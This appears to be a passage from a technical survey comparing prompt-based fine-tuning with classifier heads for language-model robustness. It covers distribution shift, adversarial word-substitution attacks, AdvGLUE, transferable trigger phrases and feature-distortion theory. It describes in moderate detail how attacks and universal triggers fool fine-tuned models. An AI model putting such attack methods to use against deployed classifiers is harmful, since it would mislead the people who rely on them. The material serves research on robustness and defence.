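The log-odds of an accuracy *x* are ln(*x* ÷ (1 − *x*)), and *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* come from a regression on many models. With ImageNet as the only reference, YFCC models averaged 2.6 points of effective robustness, and models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, averaged 6.0. With both references, these averages fell to 0.8 and 0.0 points.

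*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that most zero-shot CLIP models are clearly more robust than fine-tuned ones on the usual ImageNet distribution shifts, but that zero-shot models pretrained on captioned ImageNet pictures were not robust. Zero-shot use alone therefore doesn't make a model robust, and the pretraining data seem to matter more.

Shi and colleagues' correction requires a test set that matches each model's training data, so it is hard to apply to models such as GPT-3, whose training data are private. The same problem may have inflated the zero-shot advantage that Awadalla and colleagues found. But it doesn't explain why GPT-3 had no advantage from MNLI to SNLI, even though MNLI was just as unfamiliar to the model.

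### Five sets of reviews

Raman and colleagues mainly studied adversarial edits, but they also fine-tuned a separate RoBERTa model on 1,000 examples from each of five sentiment datasets and tested every model on all five. SST-2, IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Movie Rationales contain film reviews, and Amazon Polarity contains product reviews.

They compared prompt-based fine-tuning with two other methods. One uses an ordinary classifier head. The other first trains the new head alone while the rest of the network stays fixed, then trains the whole network, so the head's weights are no longer random when the pretrained weights start to change.

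Raman and colleagues report an average of 89.65% for prompts, about 2 points above the ordinary head and 1.3 above the head fitted first. They describe this as an average over 20 out-of-distribution tests, but it actually covers all 25 scores, including the five where the training and test data came from the same dataset. Separating the two groups makes the advantage slightly larger:

| Method | Same dataset (5 scores) | Different dataset (20 scores) |
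|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.6% | 89.2% |
| Classifier head | 91.3% | 86.7% |
| Head fitted first | 91.8% | 87.4% |

When tested on datasets they weren't trained on, models fine-tuned with prompts scored 2.5 points higher than models with the ordinary head and 1.7 points higher than models with the head fitted first. They beat the ordinary head in all 20 tests and the head fitted first in 18. For models trained on film reviews, the average lead over the ordinary head was 3.3 points on Amazon Polarity, the only dataset about other products. Some of the other pairs of training and test datasets barely differ in domain. For example, with all three methods, models trained on Rotten Tomatoes did better on SST-2 than models trained on SST-2.

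It is unclear why prompts still helped here with 1,000 examples, when in Liu and colleagues' experiments their advantage faded as the training sets grew. Raman and colleagues didn't deliberately match in-distribution accuracy, but that probably isn't why prompts helped, because the averages happened to be almost equal. Fitting the head first gave slightly higher in-distribution accuracy than prompts but still did worse on the other datasets.

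The choice of model is a more likely reason. Raman and colleagues used RoBERTa, and Gao and colleagues had found that prompts improved RoBERTa's in-distribution accuracy much more than BERT's. The prompted models also had two advantages unrelated to the lack of a new head:

- Each prediction averaged the results from four templates, and combining templates can improve accuracy by itself.
- The prompted models trained in batches of 8 and the classifier heads in batches of 32, so the prompted models had four times as many updates per pass through the data. All the models used the same learning rate, whereas Liu and colleagues tuned theirs.

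Raman and colleagues report no standard deviations for this test, and the 20 comparisons share only five training sets, so the consistent lead is weaker evidence than 20 independent wins would be. Repeating the experiment on both BERT and RoBERTa, with one template and separately tuned settings, would help show where the advantage comes from.

### Larger and left-to-right models

No study since 2025 appears to have repeated this new-domain comparison on larger or left-to-right models. Some recent work compares the two ways of fine-tuning, but on in-distribution data. Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on five multiple-choice tasks, with about 1,100 to 40,000 training examples. One method added a new head that scored each possible answer. The other trained the model to produce the letter of the correct answer, which is similar to prompt-based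 fine-tuning with letters as label words.

In models with 0.6 billion weights, the new head was 2.2 to 3.1 points better on four of the five tasks. In models with 4 or 8 billion, the two methods didn't differ significantly on any task. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) also found that a new head matched or beat instruction-style training when each patent had a single label. So the large few-shot advantage that prompts gave RoBERTa doesn't seem to carry over to these models when there is more training data. These results don't show which method is better on a new domain.

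Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, did test larger models on new data. They used prompt-based fine-tuning on OPT and OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights, but they didn't include a classifier head for comparison. After training on 128 MNLI examples, the largest models of the two families had similar in-distribution accuracy and very different strengths (guessing gives 50% on each test):

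| Model | MNLI | SciTail (science questions) | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 48.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 87.4% | 53.7% | 66.9% |

OPT would look more robust than OLMo 2 in a study that used only SciTail, but less robust in one that used only PAWS. Boglioni and colleagues also saved each model at several points during training and calculated how far its score on each new dataset was above or below the score expected from its in-distribution accuracy. These differences were positively correlated for some pairs of datasets and negatively correlated for others, and the same pair could have a positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another. If robustness were a single general ability, we would expect the correlations to be mostly positive.

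## Is prompt-based fine-tuning harder to attack than a classifier head?

Prompt-based fine-tuning is usually harder to attack than a classifier head trained on the same data, at least in models with fewer than a billion weights. Raman and colleagues found that prompts raised accuracy under attack by about 8 points on average. Nookala and colleagues found that LM-BFF's accuracy fell by a larger percentage than a classifier head's, but percentage drops are a poor way to compare these models. Most of the disagreement between the two studies goes away if we compare accuracy on the attacked text.

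### Attacking each model directly

Raman and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on the full training sets of BoolQ, SST-2 and AG News, using either a classifier head or prompts. The prompt-based models averaged logits over four templates and used the class names as label words. They then attacked each model separately on 1,000 test examples per dataset.

One of their attacks, TextFooler, replaces words with near-synonyms until the prediction changes. For each word, it tries up to 50 replacements with similar word vectors and the same part of speech. It discards an edit if a sentence encoder scores the new text as too different from the original. Raman and colleagues also limited it to 10% of the words, or 30% on AG News. An example counts as correct only if the model gets it right at first and the attack then fails to change the answer. These are the accuracies under TextFooler:

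| Dataset | Classifier head | Head with adversarial training | Prompts | Prompts with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28.2% | 39.0% | 42.9% | 52.2% |
| SST-2 | 40.2% | 44.0% | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| AG News | 42.9% | 47.7% | 51.5% | 62.7% |

Without an attack, the prompted model and the ordinary classifier head scored within 1.5 points of each other on every dataset, so a higher score before the attack can't explain the gains.

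The other three attacks were TextBugger (which tries only five replacements per word), BertAttack (which uses BERT to suggest replacements), and deliberate misspellings. Prompt-based fine-tuning did better than the ordinary classifier head in all 12 combinations of attack and dataset, by 4.4 to 14.7 points.

Adversarial training, a standard defence, adds altered inputs to the training data. Searching for real word substitutions at every step would be slow, so the version in the table alters the word vectors instead. It calculates the gradient *g* of the loss with respect to an example's word vectors, then adds

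perturbation = *g* ÷ ‖*g*‖

which is a step of length 1 in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The model then trains on the altered vectors. With prompts, the template's own words stay as they are.

Prompt-based fine-tuning without adversarial training did better than a classifier head with it. It also beat classifier heads with three more elaborate defences in all 12 combinations, though once by only 0.1 points. Adding adversarial training to prompt-based fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack by another 6.4 points on average and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than a point.

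BERT-base gave similar results, but GPT-2 was a partial exception. On AG News under TextFooler, prompts raised GPT-2's accuracy from 27.6% to 31.4%, while a classifier head with adversarial training reached 39.6%. On BoolQ, the prompted GPT-2's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 28.7% under attack, and the classifier head's fell from 61.0% to 20.2%. The prompted model lost slightly more points but remained more accurate.

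As in their new-domain test, Raman and colleagues trained the prompted models in smaller batches than the classifier heads, which might have contributed to the difference.

### Do the attacked texts keep their labels?

To check whether the attacks preserved the correct answers, Raman and colleagues gave machine learning graduate students 250 yes/no questions from BoolQ. Of these, 83 were originals and 167 were TextFooler edits that had fooled the adversarially trained prompted model.

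| | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 74% |
| Average confidence | 90% | 75% |
| Students suspected tampering | 6% | 29% |

We can use these figures to estimate how many labels the attack changed. Suppose the students were as good at answering edited questions as original ones, but edits had reversed the correct answer in a share *c* of the examples. Their measured accuracy would be:

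0.85 × (1 − *c*) + 0.15 × *c* = 0.74

This gives a *c* of about 0.16. The attack lowered the model's accuracy from 81.7% to 54.0%, so correcting the reversed labels would raise the accuracy under attack to about 58%. This estimate is rough because the 11-point fall in the students' accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points. The true *c* may also be lower, since clumsy edits can confuse readers without changing the correct answer.

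Raman and colleagues concluded that the prompted model is more robust than its score suggests. The same is probably true of the classifier heads, but the students saw no edits that had fooled them, so the study doesn't show whether correcting the labels would widen or narrow the gap.

Gupta and colleagues ran five attacks on their 19 fine-tuned models and asked GPT-4 to label the edited texts. By GPT-4's labels, three of the attacks changed the correct label on MNLI about 40% of the time, and a fourth did so more often. On AG News, the rates ranged from 11% to 32%. GPT-4 mislabelled an estimated 10–20% of the examples, so the lower rates could be mostly labelling mistakes.

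They also trained a classifier to detect edited text, and counted an attack as successful only if it went undetected and preserved the label. By this standard, TextFooler's success rate against GPT-2 XL on MNLI fell from 94.9% to 6%. The detector had an advantage because they had trained it on TextFooler's edits. Even so, accuracies like those in Raman and colleagues' table are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a real attacker would succeed.

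### Few-shot models on AdvGLUE

Nookala and colleagues used ALBERT-xxlarge, another masked language model, with 235 million weights. They trained it on 64 examples per class for six GLUE tasks (counting MNLI's familiar and unfamiliar genres separately) and tested it on AdvGLUE, whose attacks are the same for every model. They compared three prompt-based methods with a classifier head:

- LM-BFF used one hand-written template per task and added demonstrations to the input.
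- PET combined four models trained with different prompts. This version had no unlabelled text and no final classifier.
- iPET added unlabelled text over three generations of training. It drew two samples of 64 examples per class, so it may have had more labelled data than the other methods.

They also trained a classifier head on each full dataset. Their main measure was the relative drop:

relative drop = (original accuracy − AdvGLUE accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

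| Method | Original accuracy | AdvGLUE accuracy | Points lost | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier head, full data | 91.7% | 59.3% | 32.4 | 35.3% |
| Classifier head, few-shot | 66.2% | 50.9% | 15.3 | 23.1% |
| LM-BFF | 81.4% | 51.3% | 30.1 | 36.9% |
| PET | 78.6% | 57.2% | 21.4 | 27.2% |
| iPET | 80.8% | 58.1% | 22.7 | 28.1% |

LM-BFF and the few-shot classifier head have almost the same accuracy on AdvGLUE, and each does better on three of the six tasks. Nookala and colleagues concluded that LM-BFF was less robust because it has the largest relative drop in accuracy and the classifier head has the smallest. LM-BFF drops more because it is 15 points better on ordinary text. Someone choosing between them would get many more correct answers on ordinary text with LM-BFF, and about as many under attack.

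Part of the problem is that a model that guessed would show no drop. Four of the tasks have two labels and two have three, so guessing would average 44.4% on both the original and the attacked text. If we subtract 44.4 from every score, the few-shot head falls from 21.8 to 6.5, losing 70% of its advantage over guessing. LM-BFF loses 81%, the full-data head loses 69%, and PET and iPET, which combine several prompted models, each lose between 62% and 63%. By this measure, the few-shot head no longer looks unusually robust, and PET and iPET look the most robust.

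LM-BFF's result is still disappointing, because its lead over the few-shot head falls from 15 points on ordinary text to 0.4 points on AdvGLUE. As Nookala and colleagues warned, accuracy on ordinary text is a poor guide to accuracy under attack. PET kept much more of its lead and beat the few-shot head on all six tasks.

### More examples and larger encoders

Nookala and colleagues also trained LM-BFF with different numbers of examples. The table gives the results for SST-2 and the familiar genres of MNLI, with relative drops calculated from the two accuracies:

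| Examples per class | SST-2, original | SST-2, attacked | Drop | MNLI, original | MNLI, attacked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 92.6% | 56.5% | 39% | 69.1% | 49.1% | 29% |
| 32 | 93.2% | 55.3% | 41% | 75.2% | 49.9% | 34% |
| 64 | 94.0% | 54.1% | 42% | 76.7% | 47.1% | 39% |
| 128 | 94.2% | 58.8% | 38% | 80.8% | 51.7% | 36% |
| 256 | 94.7% | 63.1% | 33% | 83.2% | 53.6% | 36% |

The main comparison used 64 examples per class, the setting where LM-BFF did worst on both attacked sets. With 256, it scored slightly higher on attacked MNLI than the classifier head trained on the full dataset (51.8%), but still lower on attacked SST-2 (66.8%).

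Nookala and colleagues wrote that more examples reduced the relative drop on both tasks. But the smallest drop on MNLI was with 16 examples, when the model was worst at the task. Small differences in this table may also be noise, since the same model, trained the same way with 64 examples per class, scored 51.6% on attacked MNLI in another comparison and 47.1% in this one.

LM-BFF was more accurate under attack with larger versions of ALBERT. From the smallest version (12 million parameters) to the largest (235 million), its accuracy rose from 34.2% to 54.1% on attacked SST-2 and from 32.9% to 47.1% on attacked MNLI. The relative drop in accuracy under attack shrank from 60% to 42% on SST-2 but showed no clear trend on MNLI, where the smallest model did no better than guessing.

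Pretraining seems to matter as well as size. BERT-large has more weights than the largest ALBERT but scored 29.9% on attacked SST-2, while RoBERTa-large scored 58.8%. AdvGLUE includes edits chosen because they fooled BERT, which may have lowered BERT's score, but it also includes some chosen to fool RoBERTa.

### How far do the two studies disagree?

In most of the studies, prompt-based models are more accurate under attack than classifier heads trained on similar amounts of data. PET scored 6.3 points higher than the few-shot classifier head on AdvGLUE, and Raman and colleagues' prompt-based models averaged 8 points higher than their classifier heads. LM-BFF is the exception, and the experiments differ in several ways that might explain its result.

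The amount of training data probably isn't the whole explanation. Raman and colleagues also trained on small samples, and prompted models were still more robust. A prompted model trained on 5% of AG News, or about 6,000 articles, was about as accurate under attack as a classifier head trained on the whole dataset. Among models with equal accuracy on ordinary text, prompted models were also more accurate under attack, so prompting improved effective robustness too.

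The type of attack could matter more. A direct attack keeps trying edits until one fools the model or it runs out of options, so it can exploit weaknesses specific to that model. AdvGLUE's automatic edits had fooled other fine-tuned models, presumably ones with classifier heads, so they may be especially effective against classifier heads trained on the full data and less effective against few-shot prompted models. AdvGLUE's labels are also more reliable, because many direct attacks change the correct answer.

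LM-BFF also uses demonstrations, unlike PET and the method from Raman and colleagues. The model might learn to compare the input with the demonstrations, and altered words could disrupt that comparison. Nookala and colleagues didn't test LM-BFF without demonstrations, so their results can't separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the prompt.

Using several templates helped in both studies. PET scored 5.9 points higher than LM-BFF on AdvGLUE, but its four prompts may not explain the whole gain, because PET also left out the demonstrations and trained for 250 steps instead of 1,000.

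Raman and colleagues ran a cleaner test. On BoolQ under TextFooler, their four templates scored between 35.9% and 38.5% alone, and 42.9% when averaged. Averaging probably helps because the attacker has to find edits that change the combined prediction, but it also made prediction about 45% slower. Even the worst single template did much better than the classifier head's 28.2%, so averaging accounts for only part of the gain. They attributed the advantage to avoiding a randomly initialised head and keeping the task close to pretraining.

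### Triggers found in the pretrained model

Staying close to pretraining can also make a model easier to attack. In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) searched for triggers, short phrases that disrupt a model's predictions when added to its input. They looked for phrases that made the pretrained RoBERTa-large worse at predicting hidden words in Wikipedia text, without using a fine-tuned model or any data from the tasks they later attacked.

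The trigger phrases still worked after prompt-based fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues tested six tasks, including fake news and hate speech detection, mostly with 16 training examples per class. Their most effective set of three phrases changed about 50% of the predictions that had been correct, compared with about 18% for random words. An attack counted as successful if any of the three phrases changed the prediction.

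Xu and colleagues adapted the search to classifier heads by looking for phrases that changed the pretrained model's summary of the input. After fine-tuning, these phrases changed only about 9% of correct predictions, compared with 7% for random words. Fine-tuning with a new head changes the summary a lot, so phrases that affected the old summary may not affect the new one. Prompt-based fine-tuning uses the same blank-filling output as pretraining, so triggers carry over more easily.

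Which method is more robust therefore depends on whether the attack uses word substitution or triggers. TextFooler has to query a particular model many times to find an edit for one text, whereas a trigger can work on many texts and on models the attacker has never used. The trigger phrases from RoBERTa-large also worked against prompted versions of BERT-large.

More training data made the triggers less effective. Xu and colleagues also tried removing any word whose deletion made the text more predictable to GPT-2. On two tasks, this filter lowered the triggers' success rate by 15 to 48 points and ordinary accuracy by 2.5 to 5 points. *LinkPrompt* (2024) develops more natural-sounding triggers, which this kind of filter might miss.

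### Does the advantage last in larger models?

Raman and colleagues tested only models with under a billion weights, partly because each attack took about a day on one GPU. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned OPT models with up to 13 billion weights on film reviews from IMDb. They either added a classifier head or trained the model to answer a prompt with "positive" or "negative". Their attack used the model's gradients to choose which words to replace with synonyms. The table gives its success rate, the share of correct predictions that it changed:

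| Weights | Prompt | Classifier head |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 23.0% | 31.5% |
| 350 million | 19.2% | 27.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 18.6% | 18.2% |
| 2.7 billion | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| 6.7 billion | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| 13 billion | 15.0% | 16.4% |

Prompts lowered the attack's success rate by more than 8 points in the two smallest models but by at most 1.4 points in the others. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the classifier head was slightly harder to attack. Yang and colleagues suggest that their attack can find an effective direction more easily through a classifier head, so part of the difference in the small models may come from the choice of attack. The results cover only one dataset, and differences of about a point could easily be noise.

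The choice of model mattered far more. On the same reviews, the attack succeeded 64% of the time against a 3-billion-parameter T5 model and 17% of the time against the prompted 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model.

Instruction tuning didn't help either. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned T5 and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-T5, on IMDb. Flan-T5 was easier to attack at three of the four sizes up to 3 billion weights, and at the largest of these the attack's success rate was 75%. They suggest that the attack could identify influential words more easily because Flan-T5 had seen similar reviews during instruction tuning, but they didn't test this.

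*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen2.5 classifiers were not always harder to attack, and that size made no difference on one task. Those classifiers had no adversarial training, which Raman and colleagues found useful with both prompts and classifier heads.

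## Why would removing the new classifier head make a model harder to attack?

A new classifier head starts with random weights, and training it can damage the features (the lists of numbers a network computes from its input) learned in pretraining. Prompt-based fine-tuning adds no new head, so it should avoid this damage. Experiments by Raman and colleagues support part of this explanation. On BoolQ, a large random layer inside the head seems to cause much of the vulnerability to attack, but the rest of the prompted model's robustness advantage appeared only when Raman and colleagues averaged several templates.

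### How a random head distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, studied this damage, which they call feature distortion, in a model with two linear layers. The first layer, a matrix B, turns an input *x* into features B*x*. The head, *v*, turns the features into a prediction, *v* · B*x*. Fine-tuning adjusts both layers to reduce the squared error. With a learning rate of η, one step on an input *x* with correct answer *y* changes the first layer by

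change in B = 2η × (*y* − *v* · B*x*) × *v* *x*ᵀ

The features of any other input *u* therefore change by

change in B*u* = 2η × (*y* − *v* · B*x*) × (*x* · *u*) × *v*

The features move along *v*, which is initially a random direction. They don't move if *u* is at right angles to *x*, because *x* · *u* is then zero. Training can therefore change the features of the training inputs without changing those of very different inputs. The head adapts to the changed features, so it gives wrong answers on the unchanged ones.

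Suppose each input is a pair of numbers and the correct answer is their sum. Pretraining has produced a single feature, *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂, with *b*₁ and *b*₂ both equal to 1. The head multiplies this feature by *v*, so the best head is *v* = 1. The only training example is (1, 0), with the answer 1. Training changes *v* and *b*₁ but not *b*₂, because the second number in that example is zero.

Each small step changes *b*₁ in proportion to *v* and changes *v* in proportion to *b*₁, which keeps *b*₁² − *v*² constant. Training stops when *v* × *b*₁ = 1. These two facts determine the final weights:

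| Starting *v* | Final *v* | Final *b*₁ | Answer for (1, 0) | Answer for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |

All three models fit the training example perfectly, but only the one that started with the best head gets (0, 1) right.

Kumar and colleagues proved a more general version for two-layer linear models. Under mild conditions, if the pretrained features are perfect and the head starts from random weights, the model has some out-of-distribution error at every point in training, so stopping early can't remove it. If the head starts instead from weights fitted to the frozen features, the error is zero throughout training.

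### Fitting the head first

The proof suggests a simple remedy, which is to fit the head first, as Raman and colleagues later did for one of the methods in their new-domain test. Kumar and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning and with training only the head, using six image datasets and ten shifted test sets:

| Method | Average in-distribution accuracy | Average out-of-distribution accuracy |
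|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning reached only 61.3% out of distribution, even when the researchers used the shifted test data to decide when to stop training. But it beat training the head alone when the pretrained features were poor or the new data closely resembled the old, as the theory predicts.

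Measurements of the features fit the theory less well. In the linear model, features at right angles to the training data don't move at all, but on one animal dataset, ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of out-of-distribution images 89% as far as those of in-distribution images. Fitting the head first did reduce the movement of both groups by a factor of almost 20.

The size of the fitted head may be part of the reason. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 text datasets. On RTE, the size (norm) of the head's weights was 31.0 when they fitted it first and 0.78 after ordinary fine-tuning. In their analysis, doubling the head's weights doubles the change in the features at each step but quadruples the effect of that change on the output, so the model can make the same change to its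 output with half the change to its features. When they enlarged the head before full training, the features did change less.

Fitting the head first may not always protect the features, though. In experiments with small two-layer networks, *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) found that this method distorted them about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights kept distortion low.

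Less distortion doesn't necessarily make a model harder to attack, either. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, tested image models against tiny pixel changes chosen to fool them. On DomainNet, which contains sketches, paintings and photographs, fitting the head first raised accuracy on new styles of picture from 45.2% to 79.9% but lowered accuracy under attack from 41.6% to 19.3%. On the animal dataset, it raised accuracy under attack from 15.6% to 21.4%. They suggest that a head fitted to frozen features can rely on simple, fragile features, and that training the whole model afterwards stays too close to that solution to learn better features.

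### Which part of the head does the damage?

Raman and colleagues tested whether random weights also make text models easier to attack. RoBERTa's usual classifier head has two layers. The first, a dense layer, multiplies the 768-number summary of the input by a 768 × 768 matrix, which adds 589,824 random weights. The second scores each class, which takes another 1,536 weights for two classes.

They tried four changes to this head:

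- They removed the dense layer and kept the small output layer.
- They removed the dense layer and fitted the output layer before training the whole network.
- They kept the dense layer but started the output layer from the fitted weights.
- They added no new weights and scored the label words at the summary position instead of at a blank.

The table compares these versions with prompting, by accuracy under TextFooler:

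| Version | BoolQ | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Usual head | 28.2% | 42.9% |
| Fitted output layer, random dense layer | 33.9% | 44.2% |
| Small head | 37.4% | 46.7% |
| Small head, fitted first | 37.5% | 46.5% |
| Label words at the summary position | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| Prompt, one template | 35.9% | 48.6% |
| Prompt, four templates | 42.9% | 51.5% |

Removing the dense layer raised accuracy by 9.2 points on BoolQ and 3.8 on AG News. This supports the idea that a large random layer does damage, but removing the layer also makes the head simpler, which could also explain the gain. Fitting the dense layer before training the rest of the network would help separate the two effects.

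The small head still starts from random weights, but fitting it first made almost no difference under TextFooler. Using label words, which needs no new weights, didn't help consistently either. Kumar and colleagues' remedy therefore seems to add little here once the dense layer is gone. Under TextBugger, fitting the small head first raised accuracy by 0.8 points on BoolQ and 2 points on AG News, but the variation between runs was large enough to explain these gains.

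The version with a fitted output layer and a random dense layer is harder to interpret. Raman and colleagues fitted the output layer to the model's summary of the input, but the random layer scrambles that summary before it reaches the output layer. The model's initial predictions should therefore be little better than random, yet its accuracy under attack on BoolQ was 5.7 points higher than with the usual head. Tomihari and Sato's explanation might apply, since the fitted weights may be large enough to reduce changes to the features even if the initial predictions are useless.

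### How much comes from using several templates?

On BoolQ, a prompt with one template did no better than the repaired heads. The rest of the gain came as Raman and colleagues added templates and averaged the results:

| Templates | BoolQ | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.9% | 48.6% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 50.8% |
| 3 | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| 4 | 42.9% | 51.4% |

About half of the 14.7-point lead over the usual head on BoolQ therefore depends on using more than one template. The repaired heads were not averaged, so comparing them with an average over four templates exaggerates the benefit of prompting itself. Averaging several small heads would make the comparison fairer.

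One template beat the repaired heads on AG News by 1.4 to 2.1 points. But the standard deviations were about 1 to 2 points, and under TextBugger the best repaired head scored about the same as the template (67.2% and 67.3%). On BoolQ under TextBugger, even the advantage of four templates is uncertain. Raman and colleagues report the four-template accuracy as 46.8% in one table and 49.8% in another, and the best repaired head scored 46.4%.

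### Does the match with pretraining matter?

To test their second explanation, the match with pretraining, Raman and colleagues trained RoBERTa's architecture from random weights. Under TextFooler, the prompted version scored 11.7% on BoolQ and the version with a classifier head scored 14.8%. On AG News, the scores were 12.2% and 13.4%. Prompting no longer had an advantage, so they concluded that the match with pretraining was crucial.

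The experiment shows that the advantage depends on pretraining, but not that it depends on the match. A model without pretraining has no useful features for a random head to distort, so the advantage would also disappear if it came from avoiding feature distortion. Raman and colleagues note that the result is consistent with their explanation based on random weights, so it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

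A more informative test keeps the pretrained weights and makes the task less like pretraining. Scoring the label words at the summary position removes the blank that the model would otherwise fill. This method scored 36.5% on BoolQ, about the same as a single template (35.9%). A nonsense template, "Ruby emerald" followed by a blank, scored 36.8%, within the range of the sensible templates. If the match with pretraining helps on BoolQ, the benefit is too small to see in these results. The AG News results are consistent with a small benefit.

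Their third hypothesis was that prompts help because the label words have suitable meanings. When they replaced "true" and "false" with "jack" and "john", accuracy under TextFooler fell only from 42.9% to 42.1%. On AG News, random names scored 50.3%. Unused entries in RoBERTa's vocabulary, whose output vectors had no learned meaning, still gave 41.2% on BoolQ. These results fit Le Scao and Rush's finding that first names work well as label words when there is plenty of training data.

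Raman and colleagues also compared the random names and unused places with the small head, which scored 37.4%. They attributed the difference to the match with pretraining, but those prompted models averaged four templates, which could explain the whole difference.

Giving each class four suitable words instead of one raised accuracy on BoolQ from 42.9% to 46.1%. The model used the word with the highest logit in each set. An attacker may find it harder to lower the scores of several words at once, just as it may be harder to attack several templates at once.

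### Fine-tuning as a linear model

A prompt might also protect a model's features by giving it less to change. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, analysed when fine-tuning a network behaves like training a linear model around its starting weights. If the weights move from θ₀ to θ, the output for an input *x* is then approximately

*f*(*x*; θ) ≈ *f*(*x*; θ₀) + ∇*f*(*x*; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

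The gradient ∇*f* lists how much the output would change with each weight. Kernel behaviour requires that the straight-line approximation based on this gradient is accurate and that the gradients stay roughly the same during training.

The kernel is a measure of similarity between two inputs:

K(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*; θ₀) · ∇*f*(*x*′; θ₀)

After a gradient step on *x*′, the output for *x* changes by about −η × χ × K(*x*, *x*′), where χ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output for *x*′. Training on one example therefore mostly affects inputs whose gradients are similar to that example's. If the conditions hold, researchers can predict the result of fine-tuning from these similarities without training the network.

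Malladi and colleagues proved that prompt-based fine-tuning can behave this way in very wide networks. Their main assumption is that with a suitable prompt, χ approaches zero for every example as the pretrained network gets wider. A wide enough model would then already solve the task before fine-tuning and need only small changes. They also assume that the output stays stable as the width grows and that training can still change it. A random head can't meet the main assumption because, with two classes, it starts by giving each a probability of about 0.5, so χ is also about 0.5 in size, however good the pretrained network is.

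They tested the idea on RoBERTa-base with 14 tasks and 16 or 64 examples per class. They counted the kernel as solving a task if it reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance. By their count, it consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and fine-tuning showed kernel behaviour on 8. They chose the thresholds by hand, so these counts are only a rough guide. The table gives accuracies for three tasks with 64 examples per class:

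| Task | Prompt, fine-tuned | Prompt, kernel | Head, fine-tuned | Head, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.7% | 89.2% | 85.6% | 77.7% |
| MNLI | 68.7% | 60.4% | 50.0% | 42.6% |
| SNLI | 77.3% | 65.5% | 61.9% | 50.1% |

On SST-2, the kernel nearly matched fine-tuning when the model used a prompt but fell 7.9 points short when it used a classifier head. The researchers had already fitted the head in this comparison, so random starting weights can't explain the gap.

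On MNLI and SNLI, the kernel came no closer to fine-tuning with a prompt than with a new classifier head. The straight-line approximation reproduced only 35% of the improvement from fine-tuning on MNLI and 26% on SNLI, compared with about 93% on SST-2. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the prompt is unnatural for MNLI and SNLI, since putting "Maybe" between the premise and the hypothesis makes an ungrammatical sentence. The kernel account is therefore weakest on the tasks where Utama and colleagues found that fine-tuning brought back the word-overlap heuristic.

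Malladi and colleagues didn't test robustness, and kernel behaviour doesn't guarantee robustness. The earlier model with two weights, one for structure and one for overlap, was exactly linear and its features never changed, but it still learned the overlap shortcut.

Kernel behaviour may not be necessary for the gains under attack either. The kernel did poorly on sentiment tasks when the template was only a blank, and Malladi and colleagues think this is because the task no longer resembled pretraining closely enough. But in Raman and colleagues' BoolQ experiment, a template with only a blank scored 36.1% under TextFooler, about the same as the full sentences and 7.9 points higher than the usual head. Using random names as answers should also violate the main assumption, since pretraining doesn't make "jack" a likely answer for "true", yet it lowered the score by less than a point. Raman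 and colleagues trained on full datasets, where the linear approximation may be poor anyway, so the kernel account may still help explain few-shot training.

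## How does multitask instruction tuning work?

Multitask instruction tuning trains one model on dozens to thousands of tasks, each phrased as an instruction in ordinary language, so that it can do a new task from the instruction alone. Prompt-based fine-tuning, by contrast, adapts a model to one task using labelled examples. Training on many tasks might also make a model less likely to rely on any one dataset's shortcuts, but the evidence for this is limited.

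### From labelled datasets to instructions

Researchers usually start from existing labelled datasets, because creating many new ones would be expensive. For each dataset, they write several templates that turn an example into an instruction and an answer. The SNLI example about the dogs could become any of these:

| Format | Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question | If "Two dogs are running through a field" is true, is it also true that "There are animals outdoors"? | yes |
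| Question with options | Two dogs are running through a field. Can we conclude that there are animals outdoors? Options: yes, maybe, no | yes |
| Reversed task | Write a sentence that must be true if two dogs are running through a field. | There are animals outdoors. |

Listing the options shows the model which words to use. Without the list, it might divide its probability among many ways of saying "yes".

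The next step is to mix the datasets. If the model saw each one in proportion to its size, it would train on about 1,570 MNLI examples for every example from CB, which has only 250. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, limited this imbalance by counting no dataset as larger than 3,000 examples:

share of dataset *i* = min(*n*ᵢ, 3,000) ÷ Σ min(*n*ⱼ, 3,000)

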